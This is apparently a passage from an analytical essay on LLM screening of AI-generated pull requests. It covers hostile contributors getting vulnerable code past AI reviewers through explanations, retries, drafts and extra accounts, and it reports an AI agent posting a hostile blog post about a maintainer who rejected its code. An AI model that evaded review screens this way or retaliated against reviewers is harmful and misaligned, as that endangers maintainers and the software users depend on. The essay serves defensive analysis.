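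The default row ends at zero because the researchers selected cases that default review had approved, then reused that original run for comparison instead of running the review again. A second run might have caught some of these cases too. In *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran their own review tool twice on 44 vulnerable pull requests, and up to a quarter of the verdicts changed, depending on the model the tool used.

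Gong and colleagues also ran all 159 cases under three further conditions, with the same default reviewer and no extra restrictions on the contributors. Between 9 and 16 of the original 33 went unapproved each time, which gives a rough idea of how many a rerun might have caught. These were not exact reruns, so they can't replace the missing comparison. But if an ordinary rerun would have stopped 9 to 16 of the cases, the stricter reviews stopped only 2 to 14 more, rather than 18 to 23.

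It is also unknown how the stricter reviews would have done on the other 126 cases. They might have approved some that default review stopped. So subtracting 23 from 33 does not show that checking the root cause lowers the approval rate to 10 in 159.

The stricter reviews did not appear to block any good work. Every configuration approved the genuine fixes for the same 33 vulnerabilities, with no rejections in 198 reviews. But these were repeated reviews of only 33 fixes. A reviewer that wrongly rejects roughly 9% of good fixes would still have about a one in twenty chance of approving all 33, and Shen and colleagues' reviewers rejected correct patches at about that rate overall. The fixes were also finished work by the projects' own developers, which is likely to be easier to approve than an ordinary contribution.

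Price is a smaller worry. The default review cost $12 for the 33 cases, and the stricter reviews cost $50 to $96, so a project could afford to use a stricter one on the changes where a mistake would do the most harm.

### Stopped for the wrong reason

A screen can reject a bad pull request without finding what is wrong with it. This counts as a success in a test on single submissions, but once the contributor has dealt with the objection, the screen may accept the pull request with the flaw still in it.

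Chen and colleagues measured how often a reviewer rejects a vulnerable pull request for the wrong reason. They first recorded the fault a reviewer should name in each pull request. They then ran the review tool CodeRabbit on 31 of them and counted any critical or major security finding as a rejection. CodeRabbit rejected 24 of the 31 but named the real fault in only 16, so a third of its rejections were for the wrong reason.

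Twelve of the 31 came from real projects and had never been reported. CodeRabbit stopped ten of these and correctly diagnosed four. One of the ten let a user resume a saved run from someone else's project, because the code never checked who owned the run. But CodeRabbit objected to how the change displayed secrets in the browser. A contributor acting in good faith could fix that problem completely and still leave out the ownership check.

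CodeRabbit's main difficulty was with missing checks. When the fault was something the code should have done but didn't, CodeRabbit stopped 9 of 14 cases, and in 3 it identified the fault. When the evidence was in files that the pull request hadn't changed, it identified the fault in none of 7 cases.

Access to the whole repository may not be enough to solve this. The researchers let OpenAI's Codex search freely in three cases where the evidence was in related code with no direct link to the change. Codex rejected the pull request in four of six runs but never found the real fault. Three cases are too few to estimate a general rate, but they show that a model can have access to the evidence and still not connect it to the change.

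The researchers' own tool, PRGuard, did better. Running on a DeepSeek model, it stopped 22 of the 31 and identified the real fault in 22, though the two groups were not identical. The comparison favours PRGuard somewhat, because an earlier run with a different model had discovered the twelve real vulnerabilities.

Chen and colleagues did not have anyone revise and resubmit the pull requests. In the worst case, contributors would resolve every mistaken objection and the next review would find nothing else. CodeRabbit would then catch only the 16 cases it had diagnosed correctly, or 52% of the 31 instead of 77%. Among the twelve real vulnerabilities, the share would fall from 83% to 33%. A second review might well notice the real fault, so the actual drop should be smaller. But Zheng and colleagues found that models mistake partial fixes for complete ones, which suggests that a second review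 won't always catch the fault.

A project that tests its screen on known faults can check with little effort whether the screen rejects changes for the right reasons. For each rejection, somebody compares the stated reason with the known fault and counts the mismatches separately, because those rejections are the least likely to hold after the change is revised.

### Whether to explain a rejection

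Explaining why a change was rejected helps honest contributors fix it, but it also helps hostile ones get the change approved without fixing it. In *SWE-Review*, explanations raised the success rate of honest revisions by 13 percentage points. In Gong and colleagues' experiments, giving both the explanation and the location of the problem raised the approval rate for hostile submissions by about nine points. The studies used different tasks and numbers of rounds, so these figures can't show which group benefits more.

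They can still illustrate the trade-off. Suppose a screen rejects 1,000 unsound pull requests, 990 honest and 10 hostile, and everyone revises at the rates above. Explanations then produce about 129 extra repairs and 0.9 extra approvals of vulnerable code, or nearly 150 repairs for each bad approval. If 100 of the 1,000 are hostile, the ratio falls to about 13 to 1.

Even the second ratio looks acceptable if the model only screens changes. But if its approval is enough to merge a change, the harm from one vulnerability in a widely installed library could outweigh the benefit of 150 small repairs.

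Theorists have studied the same problem in other settings under the name strategic classification, which covers decisions about people who can change what the decision-maker sees. *Strategic Classification* (2015) gives the example of a school that looks at how many books a family owns. Parents who know this can buy books that nobody reads. People often cite the risk of such gaming as a reason to keep decision rules secret.

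Withholding explanations slowed hostile contributors but did not stop them. The verdict-only result of 11.9% was still nearly twice the 6.3% that Sonnet 5 approved in the first round of the main experiment. This fits *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021), which points out that people who can't see a rule try to work it out from its decisions, as borrowers do with secret credit scores. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) likewise assumes that people keep adapting when they don't know the current rule.

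The quality of the explanation also matters. If an objection fully identifies the real fault, the contributor can satisfy it only by fixing the fault, whatever their motives. If the objection is narrower than the fault or is about something else, a hostile contributor can satisfy it and leave the fault in place, and an honest one may believe the work is finished. Mistaken objections are common enough to worry about. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) examined 31,073 CodeRabbit comments and found that developers rejected 56.3% of them. Some of the rejected comments may have been good advice, but an agent that followed every comment would also make many changes that people had judged wrong or unnecessary.

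Gong and colleagues recommend that the reviewer explain ordinary faults but withhold locations and explanations once it finds a security problem. This helps guard against the wrong approvals that would do the most harm. But it leaves honest contributors without help on the faults that most need a correct repair, and a sudden switch to verdicts without explanations may reveal that the reviewer has found a security problem. A project could instead send the full explanation to a maintainer, who decides how much to pass on. This takes some of the maintainer time that the screen was supposed to save, but only for rejections that involve security.

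## Why automated contributors keep submitting

After a rejection, with or without an explanation, the contributor has to decide whether to try again. If all that matters to the contributor is getting the change through, another attempt pays as long as

aV > c,

where a is the chance that the attempt passes, V is what a pass is worth to the submitter, and c is the cost of making the attempt.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unsound submission passes 10% of the time, a pass is worth $20, and each submission costs 50 cents to generate and send. An attempt earns $2.00 on average, for a profit of $1.50. If the chance of passing stays at 10% after a rejection, the rejection is no reason to stop. Someone who keeps submitting until one passes needs ten attempts on average, which cost $5 and earn $20.

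The formula doesn't include the maintainer's reading time. If a maintainer spends half an hour reading a submission, and that time is worth $25, each attempt costs the maintainer $2.50 on average, because one in ten gets past the screen. The submitter makes $1.50 per attempt, so the two together lose $1. The submitter would still make $1.50 if the reading took four hours.

A stricter screen can make an attempt unprofitable by lowering the false acceptance rate, a, below c/V, the cost of an attempt divided by the value of an accepted pull request. That threshold is 2.5% here, and it would fall to 0.25% if cheaper models cut the cost of an attempt to five cents. No screen is close to that strict for faults that tests have already missed, where Shen and colleagues measured false acceptance rates of at least 45%.

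Resubmitting is less profitable if some faults are easier to miss than others. Under the uneven chances used earlier, the expected chance of passing falls with each rejection, and the first four attempts are worth $2.00, $1.00, 67 cents and 50 cents. If each attempt costs 50 cents, a submitter who takes the rejections into account would make three attempts and be indifferent about a fourth. But at five cents per attempt, the first 39 are worth making.

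The incentive to resubmit also depends on what the submitter gets paid for. If only a merge counts, and maintainers merge one in ten of the unsound changes that reach them, then passing the screen is worth $2 instead of $20. An attempt is then worth 20 cents and no longer pays. Keeping people in charge of merging therefore discourages this kind of submitter even when the screen is poor. But if merely opening a pull request brings a benefit worth more than c, such as a higher contribution count, submitting pays whatever the screen's decision.

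### Other people's time

An externality is a harm that falls on someone other than the person who caused it. *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) argues that AI slop is more than an externality because it creates a tragedy of the commons. The phrase comes from the ecologist Garrett Hardin, who in 1968 described herders sharing a pasture. Each herder keeps all the profit from adding a cow but bears only a small part of the damage from overgrazing, so every herder adds cows until the pasture is ruined. In software, the shared resource is reviewers' time and expertise, and each pull request uses some of it.

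The three draw their evidence from *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), their earlier analysis of 1,154 posts on Reddit and Hacker News. One team in those posts had six reviewers for 30 pull requests a day. The researchers picked threads in which developers used the phrase "AI slop", so the posts can't be used to estimate how common the problem is, but they do describe how it works. The Linux kernel's security mailing list is a more telling case. Different people ran the same AI tools on the same code and sent in the same bugs, which can happen even when each person is careful. The duplicates led Linus Torvalds to call the list "almost entirely unmanageable".

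Hardin's pasture is an imperfect comparison because his herders ruin land that they all need, whereas someone whose agent sends one change to a project and never returns loses nothing if the reviewers burn out. Baltes and colleagues base their proposals on the work of Elinor Ostrom, who studied communities that kept shared resources going by making and enforcing their own rules. Unlike the members of those communities, strangers with agents mostly don't depend on the resource. Their behavior is better described as a plain externality, so rules need some means of enforcement, which Baltes and colleagues accept when they ask hosting platforms to give maintainers more control. Reviewers' time is also easier to protect than a pasture is to fence, because a maintainer can close a pull request unread, but this keeps out honest work too.

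Stefan Prodan, a core maintainer of the deployment tool Flux CD, says in an InfoQ article (2026) that code-hosting platforms have an incentive to inflate AI-generated contributions to impress shareholders, and "no incentive to stop it". The second claim was too strong, because GitHub has since introduced limits on pull requests. But a platform that sells coding agents and also hosts the projects that receive their output gains from the sales, while volunteers do most of the work of handling that output.

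### Charging for rejection

A project could change the submitter's sum by asking for a deposit, which it returns if the submission passes and keeps if it doesn't. With a deposit D, an attempt pays only if

aV − c − (1 − a)D > 0.

For the submitter above, an attempt is profitable only if D is less than $1.50/0.9, or about $1.67. A contributor who passes 90% of the time loses that deposit on one in ten submissions, an average of about 17 cents per submission. A flat fee would have to be $1.50 to deter the first submitter, and the good contributor would pay it every time.

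These figures assume a screen that seldom rejects good work. GPT-4o rejected 73.2% of the correct HumanEval solutions when Jin and Chen used their most elaborate prompt. With that screen, a contributor who sent only correct code would lose $1.22 per submission. The project would also have to decide what counts as a rejection. Pull requests often close because nobody looked at them, and keeping the contributor's money would then be hard to justify.

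Even a fair deposit would shut some people out. Teenagers, people without a bank card, and contributors in countries that payment companies don't serve could not pay it. People who contribute under a pseudonym might refuse to. To some contributors, $1.67 is a significant sum. Newcomers pass less often than regulars, so they would lose more, an average of 83 cents per submission at a 50% pass rate. A volunteer who fixes the leap-day crash gains only a working library, so a small deposit and a payment form could be enough to make that person give up, while somebody who submits for profit would treat the deposit as a business expense.

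In *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026) compare the volume of contributions to an attack that overwhelms a server with requests. They warn that defensive measures may most affect rough first attempts, the kind that projects used to invite by labelling easy tasks "good first issue". The damage would take years to show, because newcomers take that long to become maintainers. Their warning is about restricting contributions in general, but it applies to deposits too.

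The deposit also has to rise with the reward. If a pass is worth $500, the break-even deposit is $55, of which the good contributor loses an average of $5.50. Getting one change into a widely used library could be worth thousands of dollars to a saboteur, so no deposit that ordinary people could afford would deter one.

### What a pass is worth

Much of the reward for submitting is reputation. The maintainer Neil Alexander explains in a blog post, *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV* (2026), that GitHub shows contributors' pictures on a project's page and a graph of daily activity on each person's profile, and that recruiters look at both. An account that had been almost inactive since 2018 had recently sent him three pull requests correcting spelling and grammar in code comments. Claude had made the corrections and was listed as co-author. The corrections were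 right, but he closed all three pull requests without comment because he didn't want a place on his contributor list to become a reward for having a machine fix typos.

He admits that this may have been unreasonable. He was also guessing at the motive, and someone returning to programming after eight years might well start by fixing typos. But a screen that checked only whether the changes were correct would have passed all three, giving the contributor good reason to send more.

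Afroz and colleagues found the same complaint on Reddit, in blogs and on a mailing list for open-source mentors. People blamed a hard job market, in which applicants pad their CVs with merged changes. One Reddit user thought some accounts were building realistic histories to prepare for attacks on the software supply chain. The owner of such an account would value merges for the trust they bring, and would do best to send good, harmless fixes at first. A screen that judges one submission at a time would have no grounds to reject them.

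An agent told only to get an issue fixed may resubmit without weighing whether another attempt is worthwhile. The person who gave the instruction may not be watching, and the agent continues until the task is done or its program stops it. The number of attempts then depends on whether anyone wrote a rule for stopping after a rejection.

An automated pipeline may keep submitting after a rejection because nobody built in a rule to stop it. *Speedrunning Open Source* (2026), by a programmer known on GitHub as kimjune01, describes a pipeline that found open issues in hundreds of projects, generated fixes and submitted them. It limited how often it contacted each organisation, but it had no waiting period after a rejection and no check against sending the same thing twice. The maintainers of jellyfin-tui, a music player for the terminal, rejected one fix because it took the wrong approach, and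 the pipeline's owner resubmitted it the next day. A maintainer asked whether this was automated and told the sender not to open any more pull requests. A third pull request followed, with some code cleanup as a peace offering, and the project blocked the account.

At Uptime Kuma, a monitoring tool, a bot closed one of the pipeline's pull requests after 15 seconds for ignoring the project's template. Six hours later the pipeline sent another that also ignored the template, and the bot closed it in 14 seconds. The maintainer did not have to read either one, but he was watching and posted the same comment four times to clutter the sender's GitHub profile with spam.

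Overall, the pipeline's owner counts 53 merges, 63 closures and eight blocked accounts. That is a merge rate of 46%, so many of the fixes were evidently welcome, and it is easy to see why the pipeline kept running. A block ends all chance of a merge at that project, but eight blocks among hundreds of projects left plenty of others to try. The owner estimates that one of these submissions took two minutes to produce and ten minutes for the maintainers to dismiss.

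Attempts were not especially cheap, however. The owner reports using a billion tokens of Anthropic's Opus model, or about 8.6 million for each pull request that was merged or closed. Even at 50 cents per million tokens, each pull request would have cost over $4, though some of the tokens presumably went on fixes that were never sent. The 50 cents per attempt in the opening example may therefore be about right for a careless agent but too low for a careful one.

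An agent can also do harm after its submission has failed. In February 2026, one published a hostile blog post about Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the Python plotting library matplotlib, who had rejected its code. Geerling (2026), in *AI is destroying Open Source, and it's not even good yet*, thinks somebody was probably running the agent on their own computer with OpenClaw, a program for operating AI agents. It is unclear whether the owner wanted the post. A maintainer who expects such a response has a new reason to leave a bad pull request open, or to close it without saying why.

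### What happened when curl stopped paying

Bounties are the clearest test of whether rewards drive submissions, because a project can end them. curl started a bounty programme for vulnerability reports in April 2019. Stenberg estimated that fewer than 5% of the reports in 2025 were legitimate, according to Axios. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project said that a bounty gives people "too strong incentives" to make up problems in bad faith. The programme ended on 31 January 2026, as Stenberg (2026) announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*.

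Less than two weeks later, in his weekly summary of 12 February, Stenberg wrote that reports had become less frequent but that it was too early to draw conclusions. Some slop was still arriving. curl had also moved its reports from the bounty platform HackerOne to GitHub at the same time, which alone could have reduced the number. It moved back in March, and in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) Stenberg dates the end of the slop problem to that return.

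The number of reports rose again, and people sent more without payment than they had when they were paid. By 11 April, reports were arriving at a little over double the 2025 rate, and a week later Stenberg described a "high volume high quality flood".

So the bounty can't have been the main reason reports kept coming, although it may have been the main reason invented ones did. Removing it lowered V for anyone submitting for the money. But over the same months, better models made reports more likely to be right and easier to produce, and finders could still get public credit because a CVE (the public record of a vulnerability) traditionally names its reporter. With so much changing at once and no similar project for comparison, nobody can say how much of the improvement came from ending the bounty.

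In October, Stenberg wrote that all of curl's key maintainers felt strained and overloaded, and the project began asking people to file less serious vulnerabilities in public so that others could help. In early November, Anthropic's scanning service, which curl had asked to join, sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. The maintainers confirmed five and classed another 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one was completely wrong and included a patch that would have introduced the flaw it described.

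In total, 41 of the 45 were real problems, and eleven of those were still waiting for a fix when Stenberg wrote about them. A perfect screen would have let all 41 through. Screening can save the time maintainers spend on unsound work, but when the good work alone is more than they can handle, they have to limit the amount or find more people.

### Volume and merge rates

Afroz and colleagues looked for a surge in contributions to 294 popular GitHub projects. They collected about 1.2 million pull requests from 2023 to 2025 and removed accounts marked as bots. They fitted a statistical model to the normal weekly pattern in 2023 and 2024, projected it into 2025, and compared the projection with the actual data. They did this for all contributors together, then separately for one-time contributors (those who had sent a project exactly one pull request or issue) and for everyone else.

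| Contributors | Pull requests in 2025, against projection | Extra per week | Merge ratio, against projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +6.80% | 520 | −1.06% |
| Recurring | +6.91% | 497 | −3.45% |
| One-time | +5.84% | 25 | −18.18% |

The percentages for the merge ratio are relative. For one-time contributors, the absolute fall was about nine percentage points, which implies that projects merged roughly four in ten of their pull requests instead of the expected five. This large drop fits the complaints about strangers who send one careless change and disappear. However, one-time contributors added little to the volume, since recurring contributors account for about 95% of the extra pull requests. Some recurring contributors may be resubmitting rejected changes, because anyone who sends a rejected change to the same project again counts as recurring.

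The merge ratio fell by 3.45% in one group and 18.18% in the other, but by only 1.06% overall. Each projection came from a separate model, so the results need not add up, but the mismatch is a reason to trust the direction of the changes more than their size. One project, the data display tool Kibana, may also have a large effect on the results. It went from an average of 364 pull requests a week in 2024 to 545 in 2025, an increase about a third as large as the excess for the whole sample, although the two figures use different baselines.

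The study also does not establish that AI caused the changes. The researchers could not see who used AI, and they had no comparison group of projects that AI had not reached. They treated everything unusual about 2025 as the effect of AI, but some of it could be GitHub's general growth. When they ran the same test with January 2024 as a pretend starting date, the pull-request measures correctly showed no effect, but the issue measures showed one. They therefore treat their results on issues with more caution.

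### The pull requests that maintainers called slop

In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (November 2026), Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose measured slop more directly, by counting the pull requests that maintainers had marked as such. They searched pull request titles and labels in 10,000 popular, well-established GitHub repositories for terms such as "slop" or "ai spam". After removing 173 false matches, they had 1,786 pull requests from 1,074 accounts in 76 repositories. The earliest dates from July 2024. The monthly number was 13 in September 2025 and 62 in January 2026. It peaked at 342 in May and stayed near that level until the data ended in July.

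Two repositories, Hugging Face's transformers library and click, a Python tool for building command-line programs, account for about 42% of the total. Half of the 76 repositories had fewer than five. The count of 76 is a minimum because many maintainers close bad pull requests without calling them "slop", and part of the growth may come from wider use of the word.

The typical pull request was small, with one commit, two changed files and 37 changed lines. Two-thirds linked to an issue, and 13.9% disclosed the use of AI at the outset. Projects merged 11 and closed 97.9% without merging them, half of these within about six and a half hours. The 97.9% is weak evidence about AI-written code in general, because maintainers are unlikely to merge something they have just labelled slop. If a merge were worth $20, 11 merges in 1,786 attempts would make each attempt worth roughly 12 cents, so whoever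 sent these either paid less than that per attempt, wanted something other than a merge, or hadn't calculated the return.

Maintainers gave a variety of reasons for flagging or closing, and sometimes more than one. These were the most common, along with some that bear on resubmission and screening:

| Reason | Times maintainers gave it | Excluding the two largest repositories |
|---|---|---|
| None stated | 439 | 100 |
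| Breach of the project's AI policy | 141 | 90 |
| Changes that made no sense | 122 | 99 |
| "Looks AI to me" | 117 | 79 |
| Pointless change | 92 | 73 |
| Duplicate of another open pull request | 76 | 48 |
| Too little evidence of testing | 67 | 64 |
| Incorrect fix | 64 | 56 |
| Issue already fixed | 18 | 7 |

According to the paper's summary, most of the pull requests were closed or marked without a reason, but the paper counts only 439 of these, about a quarter of the total. Only 64 were closed because the fix was wrong, which is consistent with other reviews of closed agent pull requests. A screening model has nothing to check when the reason given is something like "looks AI to me".

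Only 4.1% of authors protested. People who have put hours into a change tend to argue for it, so the low rate suggests that most of these authors had done little work. Some may instead have kept quiet because they were embarrassed or expected that arguing wouldn't help.

Screening models flagged almost none of these pull requests. Maintainers flagged 97.5% of them, and bots alone flagged 1.7%. Bots flagged or closed 119 pull requests in all, and CodeRabbit, a language-model reviewer, was involved in two. Electron's triage bot and scripts in GitHub Actions, GitHub's general automation service, handled the rest. A script can also call a language model, so the true number may be somewhat higher than two. Bots most often cited a breach of the contribution guidelines, such as a missing template, which a fixed rule can detect. Most maintainers in the Linux Foundation's survey said that they use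 AI tools to help vet contributions, but evidently few let those tools apply the label.

The study doesn't measure resubmission. Raskin and colleagues recorded only the latest state of each pull request, so one that a contributor reopened three times looks the same as one that a maintainer closed once. Their duplicate category covers copies of a pull request that was still open, whoever wrote it. That would include pull requests from two agents working on the same issue, but not a change that someone resubmitted after it was closed.

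The number of accounts gives a rough estimate of how much resubmission the data could contain. The 1,786 pull requests came from 1,074 accounts, so 712 (40%) were from an account that already had one in the set. Most accounts had only one, and the busiest had 52. Some of the 712 will be rejected changes sent again, and others will be new changes to different projects. Resubmissions from a new account would add to this total, as would any whose first version nobody had labelled as slop.

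## Limits on who may submit and how often

A project can reduce repeated attempts by limiting what each account may submit, or by checking new submissions against a record of rejected ones. GitHub has settings for limiting accounts, but anyone with a second account can get around them. A record of rejections works whichever account sends the change, but the check can match a correct new fix to a bad old one.

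### What GitHub offers

GitHub added its strictest settings in February 2026. Administrators can turn pull requests off, which also hides existing ones, or let only collaborators open them, according to GitHub's *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026). Collaborators are people with write access, meaning they can change the repository directly. Since June, GitHub has offered the same collaborators-only option for issues, according to its *Restrict issue creation to collaborators only* (2026).

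GitHub also introduced a milder control in June, described in *Limit open pull requests for users without write access* (2026). Administrators can cap how many pull requests a user without write access may have open in the repository at once. Anyone who reaches the cap has to close one, or get one merged, before opening another. Since August, organisations have been able to set the cap once for all their repositories (*Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026).

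Administrators can exempt up to 100 trusted people from the cap. Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, reports that GitHub added automatic exemptions on 28 October. These can cover accounts above a chosen age or people with a chosen number of merged pull requests in the repository.

According to GitHub's *Limiting interactions in your repository*, a project can also temporarily exclude accounts less than 24 hours old that have never contributed, everyone who has never contributed, or everyone without write access. These limits last from a day to six months.

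Some projects add controls of their own. The table covers both kinds.

| Control | What it depends on | What it blocks | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on open pull requests | How many the account has open | Many at once from one account | One after another, drafts, extra accounts |
| Collaborators only | Write access | All outsiders | Collaborators' own agents, stolen accounts |
| Waiting period | Time since the last rejection | Quick retries | Patient senders, extra accounts |
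| Age or activity flag | The account's history | New or unusually busy accounts | Old accounts, slow agents |
| Vouching | A known contributor's word | Unknown people | Whatever a vouched-for person sends |
| Contributor agreement | A signature made in a browser | Agents that nobody is attending | Agents whose owner signs |

### Why a cap on open pull requests still allows retries

The cap limits how many pull requests are open at one time, not how many are submitted, so it restrains submitters less when the screen works faster. If an account may have C open and each stays open for an average time W, the account can submit about C/W per unit of time. Half of the unmerged slop pull requests that Raskin and colleagues found had closed within about six and a half hours. If every one took that long, a cap of one would still allow 3.7 attempts a day. If the screen closed bad submissions after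 a minute, the same cap would allow 1,440 a day.

Leaving rejected pull requests open wouldn't help much, because the contributor can close them. A contributor can also push new code to an open pull request and get another verdict without using another slot. Drafts don't count towards the cap, so if the screen runs on them, a contributor can revise a draft until it passes and only then mark it as ready. A project that wants to limit attempts has to count verdicts, including those on drafts and on later versions of the same pull request.

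GitHub's bug bounty program limits how many reports a newcomer may send, however quickly GitHub deals with them. Newcomers may send up to four while they build up a track record, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub revamps bug bounty program with new VIP tier, payout changes* (2026).

A waiting period after each rejection would also slow retries. GitHub's documented limits don't include one, so a project would have to write its own script. With a one-week wait, five attempts take four weeks, but an unsound change with an independent 10% chance of passing on each attempt would still get through 41% of the time. The wait would have stopped the automated pipeline's quick resubmissions to jellyfin-tui and Uptime Kuma, at least from that account. It would also delay an honest contributor whose good patch the screen had rejected. A project could sensibly waive the wait when a maintainer has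 asked for a revision.

GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* gives no figures on whether the cap reduces the load in practice. It quotes three satisfied maintainers. Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT, a project for building AI agents, says the cap has made his team want to review pull requests again, and Mike McQuaid of Homebrew, a software installer, says it keeps contributions at a level the maintainers can handle. These reports are believable because maintainers know their own queues, but GitHub chose whom to quote, in a post promoting the feature.

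The monthly counts of flagged pull requests from Raskin and colleagues don't show a drop. Maintainers flagged 327 of the pull requests opened in June, when the cap became available, and 335 of those opened in July. This is weak evidence against the cap, because six weeks is a short time and nobody recorded which repositories had switched it on. A proper test would compare projects that adopted the cap with similar ones that didn't, and count repeat submissions as well as the total.

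### Age, activity and trust

A project can treat accounts differently according to their history. A bot at Hugging Face's transformers library flags pull requests based on the author's profile. Common reasons it lists include a new account and an unusually high number of forks (copies of repositories) within 24 hours. In the data from Raskin and colleagues, bots gave the profile as a reason 12 times, all at transformers, and maintainers gave it 82 times.

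Checking the fork count makes some sense because contributors normally fork a repository before proposing a change, so a pipeline working through hundreds of projects creates many forks. But the check can also flag a person fixing the same deprecated function in twenty libraries, and it can miss an agent that forks two repositories a day. An account age requirement is even easier to get around, because somebody can register accounts now and use them next year.

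These limits do not identify agents. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) reports that Claude Code, Codex and most Cursor pull requests come from the developer's own account, so a rule against bot accounts would mostly catch products such as Copilot and Devin, which have their own accounts. This hardly affects GitHub's cap, which counts pull requests that an agent opens for someone towards that person's limit.

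Under vouching, an unknown contributor needs a known one to speak for them. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) reports that the maintainers of Ghostty, a terminal program, automatically close pull requests from anyone who hasn't been vouched for. This is hard to get around with spare accounts, since someone would have to vouch for each one. It also leaves the judgment to someone who may know the contributor. But vouching is based on past conduct, and the contributor may later hand the account to an agent and stop checking its work.

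Trusted accounts are also the ones an attacker most wants. Chiang worries that projects will mistake limits on outsiders for a security measure, and points out that the malicious releases in two well-known attacks, the backdoor in the compression library xz and the Shai-Hulud worm, came from developer accounts that people already trusted. In *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user*, posted to the mailing list of the mapping program GRASS, Choinière (2026) gives one reason to leave the list of exempt people empty: the cap then still applies if someone hijacks a regular contributor's account. But GitHub also exempts some contributors automatically. A few merged typo fixes could be enough to lift the cap, which gives people building up a false history another reason to send them.

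AutoGPT uses a contributor licence agreement to check that a person is involved. Such agreements normally set the legal terms for a project's use of contributed code. Tindle explains in GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?* that signing AutoGPT's agreement requires a browser and a GitHub login on a separate site. If nobody has signed after a week, the project closes the pull request and invites the contributor to sign and reopen it.

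Agents were bad at this when Tindle gave the interview in May 2026, partly because few people want an agent logged into GitHub with broad access to their account. The barrier therefore depends on owners' caution as well as on what agents can do, and either could change. The signature also shows only that somebody was there to sign. Of the AI policies that Hora and Robbes collected, 74% require a human in the loop, which usually means a person who has read and understood the change, but an owner can sign within a minute without reading it.

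### The most that a limit per account could remove

A lifetime limit of one pull request per account would have blocked at most 712 of the 1,786 slop pull requests (40%), because the other 1,074 were each the first in the set from their account.

GitHub's cap applies within one repository or organisation, so repeats within a repository are the more relevant count. Raskin and colleagues report an average of 15.88 authors for each of the 76 repositories, or about 1,207 author-repository pairs. Allowing each author one pull request per repository would have removed at most 579 pull requests, or 32%. The other 133 repeats came from people who had moved on to another repository. GitHub acknowledges that its cap does not stop people from spreading pull requests across hundreds of projects, and says it is exploring controls that would.

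| Repositories | Slop pull requests | Authors | Most that one per author could remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| click | 291 | 256 | 35 (12%) |
| transformers | 454 | 298 | 156 (34%) |
| All 76, limit within each repository | 1,786 | 1,207 pairs | 579 (32%) |
| All 76, limit across repositories | 1,786 | 1,074 | 712 (40%) |

Even these estimates overstate the effect of GitHub's cap, because they assume a limit of one pull request per author for life, which is far stricter than one open at a time. The data also can't show how many good second contributions the lifetime limit would have turned away, because they contain only pull requests that maintainers called slop. At click, the main problem was evidently the large number of accounts that each sent one pull request, which no limit above zero would have prevented.

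The figures assume that everyone keeps to one account. If one person controls m accounts and each may make k attempts, the person has mk attempts. The chance of getting an unsound change through, with independent verdicts, becomes

1 − (1 − a)ᵐᵏ.

With a false acceptance rate of 10% and two attempts per account, one account succeeds 19% of the time and five accounts 65%.

How many accounts a person will open depends on how much money and effort each one takes. In the earlier example of a submitter working for profit, an attempt earned $1.50 on average after costs, so an account good for two attempts is worth $3. This submitter will keep opening accounts as long as the money and effort for each one come to less than $3. Age requirements and agreements make accounts somewhat harder to open. Vouching adds the most difficulty, because the submitter has to persuade a new person each time.

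### Remembering what the project rejected

By keeping a record of rejections, a project can catch a rejected change that is resubmitted from a new account. For each rejection, the project stores the issue number, the files and lines changed, the code and the objection. When a new pull request arrives, the screening program looks for stored rejections for the same issue, the same lines or similar code. If it finds one, it gives the model the old objection with the new diff and asks whether the fault is still there.

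There seems to be no published measurement of how well software can detect duplicates among agent-written pull requests. Ehsani and colleagues identified the duplicates in their sample by reading maintainers' comments, which shows how common duplicates are but not whether software could find them. Their category also includes pull requests that weren't resubmissions, such as one that a project closed because a larger one had absorbed it.

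The closest measurement concerns bug reports. *PROBE* (2026), a study of how well coding agents find bugs, needed to recognise when two reports described the same one. The researchers computed six measures of similarity for each pair and passed the pair to a language model if any one of them reached its threshold. One measure was the overlap between the lines that the two reports pointed to:

overlap = lines in both / lines in either.

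The threshold was 0.02. Two reports that each cover 50 lines pass if they share two, since 2 of 98 distinct lines is just over 0.02. The thresholds were deliberately loose to avoid losing duplicates before the model could compare them. On pairs not used to set the thresholds, the filter kept 472 of 474 duplicates.

That is an excellent result for a first filter, and a project could copy the design. The result is weaker evidence about resubmitted code, because the people or agents who wrote those reports had no reason to disguise them. The 472 also counts only the duplicates that survived the filter, not the unrelated pairs that the model then wrongly joined.

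Each kind of match has a weakness. A third of the slop pull requests linked no issue, and a contributor can always leave the number out or open a new issue. Changed files are weak evidence in a busy part of the code. Renaming variables or moving the fix into another function makes the code look less similar. Timing is nearly useless, because *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) found that 79.4% of agents' pull requests were open at the same time as another agent-written one in the same repository.

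False matches are harder to avoid than missed ones. In the calendar library, a first contributor makes every fourth year a leap year, and the project rejects the fix because it treats 29 February 1900 as a valid date. A second contributor adds the missing rule, that a century year is a leap year only if it divides by 400. Both changes address the same issue, edit the same line of the same file, and share most of their text, so the correct fix is the closest match to the rejected one by every measure in the record. Most slop pull requests are short, and short changes to the same place tend to look alike.

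The risk of a false match also grows as the project stores more rejections. If a new submission has a one in a thousand chance of falsely matching each stored rejection, and those chances are independent, it has a 39% chance of falsely matching at least one of 500. A project can reduce this risk by comparing submissions only with rejections from the same part of the code, and by deleting old rejections when that part has changed.

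A false match does little harm if the project carries forward the earlier objection but not the verdict. In the example, the model would check whether the new code accepts 29 February 1900, find that it doesn't, and pass the fix. If the screen repeated the old verdict for anything similar, it would reject the only contributor whose code was correct.

Even when the screen correctly matches resubmitted code to an earlier submission, repeating the old verdict will repeat some mistaken rejections. If everyone could resend the same code to the earlier screen, with both error rates at 10%, until it had received five independent verdicts, a screen that recognized every resubmission would replace those five verdicts with one.

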